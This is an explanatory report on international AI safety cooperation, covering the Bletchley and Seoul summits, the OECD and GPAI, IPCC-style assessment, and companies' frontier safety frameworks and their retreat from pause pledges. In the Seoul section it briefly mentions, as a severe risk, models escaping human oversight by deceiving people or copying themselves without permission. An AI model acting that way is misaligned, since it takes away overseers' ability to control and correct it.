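# International cooperation on AI safety: the summits, the scientific reports and what they can lead to

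## What governments were trying to solve, and what existed before 2023

Governments cooperate on AI safety to understand and limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They focus mainly on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks where older systems did one, and especially on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The dangers include accidents, systems that people can no longer control, and misuse, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks.

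International cooperation on AI safety took its present shape in November 2023, when the British government invited other governments and the leading AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) followed, and Geneva is to host the next in 2027. Governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They linked their new testing institutes in a network and created a scientific panel of 40 experts through the UN General Assembly. In November 2026 heads of government and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. The problem these efforts address is older than the summits, and so are some of the institutions that governments copied or tried to improve on.

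### Why restraint is hard to reach alone

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train frontier models. People almost everywhere use them, either over the internet or by downloading the model if its developer publishes it. A government elsewhere can regulate what companies sell on its territory, but it has no say over how a foreign company trains and tests a model. Harm from a model can also spread beyond the country where it was developed, since malicious software can cross borders in seconds and a pathogen can do so in days.

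The governments that do have authority over the developers fear that caution at home will hand the lead to someone else. An example with invented numbers shows how this fear can leave everyone worse off.

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint (slower development, with testing and safeguards before release) and racing. If both choose restraint, AI is worth 6 to each. If only one races, its lead adds 3 to its own payoff and takes 3 from the other's. Each state that races also adds to the risk of a disaster. Because the harm would cross borders, this lowers both states' payoffs by 2.

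| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This can happen even if neither is hostile or mistaken. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and this form of it the prisoner's dilemma.

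In a model with two states, a lead is worth L, and each state that races does harm h to itself and to the other. Racing changes a state's result by L − h, so a state gains by racing whenever L is larger than h. But if both race, the leads cancel and each is 2h worse off than if neither did. The dilemma therefore exists whenever h is between zero and L.

Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about the value of h. Someone who thinks catastrophe is speculative will put h near zero, and at that value there is little to cooperate about. If h is 4, a state that races alone gets 5 rather than the 6 it would have got from restraint, and it does better to hold back even if its rival races. Good evidence alone would change the course of governments that wrongly believed h was 2, but it is not enough if h really is 2, because both states can know the table perfectly and still race.

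A penalty would help in that case. Racing brings a state a net gain of 1, so a penalty above 1 removes the temptation if it is certain to be imposed. If outsiders catch cheating only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 2. This is why proposals for stronger rules often include verification, meaning checks by outsiders that a state or company is doing what it promised.

The example leaves out the races between companies within each country, the fact that governments meet more than once and can repay each other's conduct, and the fact that nobody knows the real payoffs. It also leaves out most of the world. A third state without a frontier developer would lose 4 when A and B both race and has no move to make, which helps explain why such states have asked to be included in the talks.

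### Five kinds of instrument

Governments and companies have tried to change this situation with instruments that differ a great deal in force.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What holds anyone to it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments, usually at a meeting | Reputation; it does not bind in law |
| Voluntary company commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Reputation, unless a law or regulator takes it up |
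| Technical standard | Standards bodies, with experts from industry and government | Nothing by itself; laws and contracts can require it |
| Treaty | States | International law, for the states that join |
| Scientific assessment | Experts whom governments appoint | Nothing; it reports what is known and how surely |

Of these, only a treaty can readily attach inspections and penalties to racing. A treaty would still need a standard, because two states that define "tested" differently cannot tell whether either has kept its word. A scientific assessment affects what governments believe about h.

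Non-binding texts also vary in strength. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, sorts its texts by legal force in a note attached to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its "decisions" bind every member that does not abstain. Its "recommendations" are not binding, but countries that adhere to them are expected to do their best to follow them. Texts that ministers adopt at a meeting usually set out general principles or long-term goals. Most of the summit declarations are closest to this last type.

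### The OECD AI Principles

The recommendation, better known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first AI standard agreed between governments. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to help prepare it, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's 36 members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

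The five OECD principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. They come with five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. Their most lasting effect may be a shared definition of an AI system, which lets rules refer to the same thing even when they differ in other ways. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use the definition in laws or guidance.

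The Principles were a weak answer to the two-state problem, which their drafters had not designed them to solve. Under the safety principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks, but each country decides what is reasonable. The text sets no capability threshold (a level of ability at which a model would need extra safeguards) and provides for no tests, inspections or penalties. An OECD committee was due to report on implementation after five years, and in 2024 it found that the Principles were in use and still relevant but needed updating. That year's revision, half a year after the Bletchley Park summit, added the clause closest to present worries about frontier AI. Under the clause, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

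### The Global Partnership on AI

A second, more ambitious effort began in June 2018, when Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, the leaders of Canada and France, announced that they wanted an international panel on AI. Under the mandate Trudeau published later that year, the panel would produce "reports and assessments, at the request of its members", on subjects from scientific advances to geopolitics. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments.

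The plan divided opinion from the start. United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* argued that both fields are complex and uncertain, and that a panel could give governments a common base of facts for measuring progress. *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI" Will Only Set Back Global Cooperation on AI* (Chivot, 2018) rejected the plan outright. The United States stayed out at first. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reports that American officials worried the group would hold back AI development with rigid rules. They dropped their opposition in May 2020, as they grew more wary of a world shaped by China's view of the technology. Both positions seem to reflect concern about rival states.

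The body that started work in June 2020 had a new name, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), and a milder purpose. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), fourteen countries and the European Union promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. The founders, which did not include China, set up four working groups, on responsible AI (co-chaired by Bengio), data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

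GPAI brought experts and officials together, and its groups produced reports, mostly on subjects not closely related to frontier risk. For example, the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists projects for 2024 on the transparency of algorithms in the public sector and on governments as suppliers of data for AI. GPAI did not produce a regular assessment endorsed by all members, which had been the point of copying the IPCC.

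GPAI's problems were partly organisational. The OECD housed its secretariat, while centres in Montréal and Paris ran its working groups. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* observes that Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and that in effect two countries organised all the substantive work. The hosting agreement was due to expire in December 2023, and members spent that year negotiating a replacement (GPAI, 2024). GPAI might have been the natural home for a scientific assessment of AI, but its members were still negotiating its future when governments began to ask for one. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work in a partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024).

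### How the IPCC makes a report

People still use the IPCC as their model, often without much attention to how it works. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it has 195 member states. Its unpaid authors review published research, and the IPCC does none of its own. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit warming.

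Under the procedures in IPCC (2018), governments are involved in a report from the start. Experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the scientists whom governments elect to lead the work) nominate the participants. The member governments, meeting as the Panel, then decide whether to produce the report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

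The same three sources, which include governments, then nominate authors, but the Bureau of the working group makes the selection and may add others whose publications it knows. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of new and experienced authors. Each group of authors should include at least one person, and normally two or more, from developing countries.

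The authors write a first draft from the literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. They must set out rival views that have significant scientific support and state, in a fixed vocabulary, how confident they are in each main finding. Outside experts then have about eight weeks to comment, and anyone with relevant expertise can register to do so.

A second draft follows, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. Experts and governments review both at the same time, and each government sends a single set of comments. Each chapter has Review Editors, who did not write it and who check that the authors take all substantive comments into account. After another revision, governments send written comments again, but only on the summary.

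The IPCC (2024) counts 206,478 review comments on its Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, including about 14,000 from the final government round. It publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so readers can check what reviewers objected to and how the authors responded.

In the final plenary session, government delegates go through the summary line by line until they agree on every sentence, a process the IPCC calls "approval". The authors attend and can refuse wording that the chapters do not support. The chapters are far too long for line-by-line review, so they receive "acceptance" instead, which means that governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the text (IPCC, 2024).

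This last step is both the most admired and the most criticised part of the procedure. A government that has agreed to each sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science at the next negotiation. But it has also had its chance to soften the sentences. *Politics of approval*, a study of how governments influence IPCC texts, traces the attempts back well before the plenary, to the election of the Bureau and the approval of the outline. The rule that authors can veto unsupported wording protects against false statements, and rather less against vague ones or omissions. (Whether the reports changed climate policy is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

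The IPCC also publishes full assessments only every five to seven years, which would be far too slow for frontier AI, where a model can be out of date within a year. The need for consensus can delay publication further. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) describes nearly three years of argument over when to publish the next assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want the three main volumes by 2028, in time for that year's climate talks. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya want more time, saying that scientists from countries with fewer resources could not otherwise participate properly. On 4 December 2026 the members agreed a budget for 2027 but again postponed a decision on the timetable, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

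### The calls of 2023 for an "IPCC for AI"

The idea came back in 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI a concern for heads of government and while the G7 was negotiating a code of conduct for developers in its Hiroshima process. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that AI needed a body like the IPCC to advise on its risks and benefits. In October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, made a similar case in the *Financial Times*. They wanted an independent, expert-led panel to tell governments what AI systems could do and what was likely to come next.

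The shared label obscured a choice between independence from governments and endorsement by them. Governments set the IPCC's outlines and negotiate its summaries, so it is not independent in the sense that Suleyman and Schmidt had in mind. A panel whose experts are solely responsible for the text can publish within months, but without government endorsement of its findings. Giving governments final approval secures that endorsement but may take years.

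On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, British prime minister Rishi Sunak said he would propose a global expert panel there. He cited the IPCC as his inspiration. The countries at the summit would nominate the panel's members, and the panel would first produce a report on the state of AI science.

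## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the first summit and its declaration

By then the British government had been preparing the summit for almost five months. Sunak announced it on 7 June 2023, while visiting Washington to meet President Joe Biden. In May the G7 leaders had agreed in Hiroshima that they wanted a shared approach to AI, and Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. A week before the announcement, dozens of experts warned that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* linked the summit to all three events and promoted Britain as a base for AI companies.

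On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research on evaluations and standards, and a demonstration of what safe AI could do for the world. The objectives did not include binding rules. The government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) then narrowed the subject to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control.

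The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups. Dao Insights reported that those attending included US vice president Kamala Harris, von der Leyen, Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni, Elon Musk and China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui.

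### The dispute over inviting China

Wu was the most contested guest. Foreign secretary James Cleverly had confirmed China's invitation during a row about alleged spying in the House of Commons. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded a leading AI nation. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had said the week before that China was a threat and that engaging with it made Britain look weak, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*.

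A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. According to The Independent, she argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control, and that the worries that led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should have applied to the summit too. She added that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed there. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that she wanted Britain to work with its allies.

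In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China had accepted its invitation to the summit, but LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* quotes him as less than "100% certain" that it would attend.

China came and endorsed the Declaration. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that those who had opposed the invitation, and those who had thought agreement with China impossible, "were wrong". He had a good case against the second group, but Truss's prediction about China's conduct remained untested because the Declaration contains almost nothing that a government could be caught breaking. The strongest argument for the invitation was that China is one of the few states whose restraint would change the outcome of an AI race.

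### What the Declaration contains

Governments agreed the Declaration on 1 November, the first day. The official text is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It lists 28 countries and the European Union:

- **Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom
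- **Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea

New Zealand, which was on the guest list, joined on 23 October 2024.

The declaration's first three paragraphs concern AI in general. The signatories welcome its benefits and observe that people already use it in housing, employment, health and justice. They list issues that need urgent attention, including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and mostly look to existing organisations to address them.

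The fourth paragraph covers frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. They trace the risks to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. In their view, this is partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that amplify disinformation.

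In the Declaration's best-remembered sentence, the signatories see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the models' most significant capabilities. They give no probability or date and do not define a catastrophe. The word "extinction" does not appear, although Sunak had quoted an expert warning about extinction six days earlier. A government that thinks disaster likely and one that thinks it barely possible could both accept this wording. In terms of the two-state example, the signatories agreed that *h*, the harm from racing, might be large, but did not estimate its size. Even so, the United States and China had now endorsed the same statement of the danger.

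In the fifth paragraph, the signatories call many of the risks "inherently international" and resolve to cooperate on them. They also say that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws. They resolve to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. "As appropriate" qualifies only "act", the one verb of the three that would demand much of a government. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the Declaration.

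The signatories affirm that frontier AI developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make their systems safe, including by testing them. The signatories also "encourage" everyone concerned to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities.

In the rest of the declaration, governments agree to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and keep it current as capabilities grow. Each will develop risk-based policies, including more transparency from developers, better evaluations and more expertise in government. They also agree to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, continue a global dialogue, and meet again in 2024.

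The Bletchley Declaration sets no capability thresholds and does not require companies to submit models for testing or governments to pass laws. It provides for no verification or penalties, and its only deadline is the next meeting. It also does not address military AI or whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download.

### What else the summit produced

The more concrete results came on the second day, when the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) sets out the terms and adds Mexico to the list of countries. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the writing and provided the secretariat. His group would summarise existing research on frontier AI, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit.

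The panel of national nominees that Sunak had proposed a week earlier now had only an advisory role, while Bengio and a group of academics wrote the report. This was close to the independent model Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted, with no line-by-line approval by governments.

Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Sunak had promised the British one on 26 October, and Harris announced the American one on 1 November. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts the two among the summit's major tangible outcomes. The American institute was to put into practice a risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Britain had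 already agreed partnerships with the American institute and with Singapore when the UK government published *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

The institutes mattered because on 2 November a smaller group reached an understanding on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out its terms. The parties were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not a party. Sunak described the governments as "like-minded".

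Each government that joined the understanding accepts a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in its country. The tests should take place before and after release and cover dangerous capabilities, especially those that affect national security and public safety. Governments plan to share the results, when they can do so safely, with countries where companies will offer the model, and to work towards common testing methods. Most of the ten companies are American, so most of this responsibility fell to the US government.

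British officials described the outcome more firmly. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. In the statement itself, the parties mostly acknowledge responsibilities and governments say what they "plan" to do. It does not oblige a company to hand over a model by a given date, and no one promised to hold back a model that failed. Axios called the agreement non-binding. It gave governments a possible way to learn about a model before its public release, which they had lacked. But it did little to reduce the incentive to race, because the state that the others most feared losing to was not part of it.

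Some participants wanted to go further. The Chair's Summary records suggestions that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and that governments should start testing models early in training. Another proposal would require developers to prove certain models safe before release, and would presume those models dangerous until they did. Capability thresholds could determine which models had to pass through such "gates". Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, a virtual one that South Korea would co-host within six months and one in France a year later.

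### The critics and the organisers' replies

Much of the criticism came before the summit opened. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the British Trades Union Congress (TUC), published an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), written for Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the letter, set out their case. The signatories objected to the focus on remote "existential risks" when algorithms were already costing people their jobs and discredited predictive policing was already harming them. They also called the summit a "closed door event" at which the companies building frontier systems could shape the rules.

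The organisers defended the summit's narrow focus by saying that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle them. *AI Safety Summit*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. AlgorithmWatch countered that the choice of topic decides who gets attention and therefore power. The organisers' point about duplication was reasonable, but the bodies they pointed to included the OECD and GPAI, neither of which could compel anyone to act. Although the Declaration covers present harms at some length, its programme of work is almost entirely about frontier AI.

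Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, defended the short guest list by citing the small venue and the need for a focused discussion in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people came. Officials also held four preparatory events with the Royal Society and other bodies, and took questions from the public online. The complaint about exclusion was strongest on behalf of workers. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, were on the official guest list, but no trade union was. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, the union federations that signed represented hundreds of millions of workers.

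The charge that companies dominated the summit is harder to judge. *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (UKTN, 2023) found that half of the 40 industry guests were American, yet universities and civil society groups outnumbered industry on the list. Civil society representatives attended on the second day, but only governments and companies appear as parties to the testing understanding. Sunak replied that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that governments needed their cooperation to test the models. Governments did need that cooperation in 2023, when access depended on the companies' goodwill, and this gave the companies considerable leverage.

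Amnesty International UK wanted the summit to move governments closer to regulation. Sunak had already declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This is a fair argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a duty to share test results with a government, since those results would have helped the government understand the technology.

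### Which promises were kept

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024. The French summit took place in February 2025, about three months later than planned. Bengio's group published an interim report on time, shortly before the Seoul summit. On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum under which their institutes would work together on the commitments made at Bletchley Park. Donelan (2024) told Parliament in *AI Safety Research* that the memorandum would let the institutes build a compatible programme of research. The two institutes later tested some models before release.

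The promise to bring in more countries produced less. New Zealand, which had already been invited to the summit, is the only country added to the official list of the Declaration's supporters.

Most of the promises that governments visibly kept had been assigned to a named person or institution, and often had a date. It is much harder to judge whether the signatories have acted "as appropriate", or whether developers have been open enough about their plans, because the Declaration contains no measure of either. The next summit's hosts tried to get more specific promises from the companies.

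## Seoul, May 2024: what companies promised and what they did

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. By then the testing plans made at Bletchley Park were running late. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico had reported in April that three of four leading developers had not yet given the British institute the early access they had agreed to. In Seoul the hosts asked each company to decide which risks it would refuse to run and to publish its decision, steps it could take on its own.

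### What governments agreed

Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The same governments had joined the understanding on testing at Bletchley Park, so China was again missing. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) gives innovation and "inclusivity" equal standing with safety. The leaders recognise that frontier developers have a "particular responsibility", but they only "note", rather than endorse, the commitments that companies made the same day. In an annex, they agreed to work towards a network of their testing institutes.

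Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement on the second day. China attended their meetings but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also not among the signatories, but Mexico and New Zealand are.

The ministers were more precise than the Bletchley signatories about what would make a risk severe. They gave two examples: a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to find the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to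 deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". But the ministers wrote of an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which a government could honour without ever accepting a threshold.

### The companies' eight commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the more demanding text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two Emirati (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Zhipu signed although China's government had not joined the testing understanding.

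Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on severe risks: which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models, how it tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic had published the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, as METR's *Published company policies* shows. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and keeps track of these documents.)

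AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first, companies agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also take account of tests by outsiders, including their home governments, as appropriate.

Under the second paragraph, companies set a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose that threshold, and monitor how close their models are to it. They may define it by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by other factors such as the safeguards in place. A closing note adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

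In the third paragraph, companies promise to explain how they will keep risks below their thresholds, including how they will protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The fourth paragraph contains the strongest promise in any summit text up to that point. Companies will continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can bring the risk that low.

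The other four paragraphs are about accountability. Companies promise to keep improving their methods, assign people and money to the work, and explain what part outsiders play in it. They also promise to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They may give governments information that they withhold from the public.

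Taken literally, the fourth paragraph commits each company to restraint whatever its competitors do, a choice that neither state in the two-state example had reason to make. But each company sets its own threshold, assesses its own model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as long as they published their reasons, and nobody had the job of checking whether they kept their commitments.

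### Who published a framework

Progress was slow at first. In September 2024, four months after the summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga and colleagues, counted four companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, an American start-up. Only Magic had published its framework after the summit.

Magic, NVIDIA and two Chinese companies, 01.AI and Minimax, joined the commitments over the following months, bringing the total to 20. The official list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) last grew on 7 February 2025. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still showed seven signatories without a framework. NVIDIA had published one by December, which left the following position.

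| Position in December 2025 | Signatories (* joined after the summit) |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic\*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA\*, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a policy for AI on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI\*, Inflection AI, Minimax\*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

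Twelve of the twenty signatories had published safety frameworks, a reasonable result for a promise without a penalty. The twelve include every leading American developer. The gap is in China, where none of the three signatories had published one and two of the best-known developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed.

A company could publish a document without fulfilling its promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies against each component of the commitments shortly after the deadline. It found that most had fallen short on at least one, including Meta, xAI and Mistral.

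### How specific the frameworks are

The most detailed examination comes from the research group SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ran from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

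The median score was 18%. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) came first, followed by G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, and Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades. A more informative figure may therefore be 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on every point. Most of the gap between 18% and 54% cannot be blamed on immature science, because each missing provision is already in some competitor's framework.

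Thresholds were among the weakest parts. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for expressing them in numbers. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to build a weapon, without saying how much help would be meaningful. OpenAI set a more exact threshold for AI that improves itself, which would be crossed if its models advanced by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

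Some companies also state the size of the harm they want to avoid: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for xAI, and thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, for OpenAI. But none of the twelve combines the size of a harm with its probability, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would stop at a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster or at one in a million. Most of these thresholds fail the Seoul text's standard that it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed them.

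The companies did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis. They did much worse on letting anyone else check the decision. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. One case from 2025 suggests that the difference can be large. xAI's draft framework, published around the deadline, contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them. It published no model card (the usual report on how a developer tested a model) with the release, although it had committed to share its evaluation results. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.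 Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

The nearest comparison for judging what companies did is their record on the promises they made to the White House from July 2023. The Seoul signatories affirmed much the same practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and protecting model weights, and nine of the original sixteen had also made the White House promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the White House promises, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

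Some of those eleven companies probably protect their models well. Wang and colleagues counted a practice as absent if they found no public evidence of it, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But a promise does little to reassure competitors or other governments if they cannot check that it was kept.

### The retreat from the pledge to stop

From the start, most companies hedged the pledge not to develop a model whose risks are too high. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50% on it. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. Meta's pledge applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the pledge would no longer apply once a competitor's model could do the same. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision let the company weigh its risks against those that competitors were already creating.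 It also replaced a measurable threshold, AI research moving at about twice its 2020–2024 speed, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The earlier policy would have allowed it to lower its requirements if a less careful competitor reached the same capabilities. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic published its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires and as xAI and Google DeepMind had not clearly done for their changes. But the change is hard to reconcile with the fourth commitment, which has no exception for competition.

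The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades for safety frameworks ran from B- to F. The reviewers advised Anthropic to restore its pledge and noted that Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no framework two years after promising one.

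The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that outlook, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. Both are reasons to treat the grades with caution. It is easier to establish that companies weakened their pledges, because anyone can compare the versions. Stelling and colleagues had independently reached the same view of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

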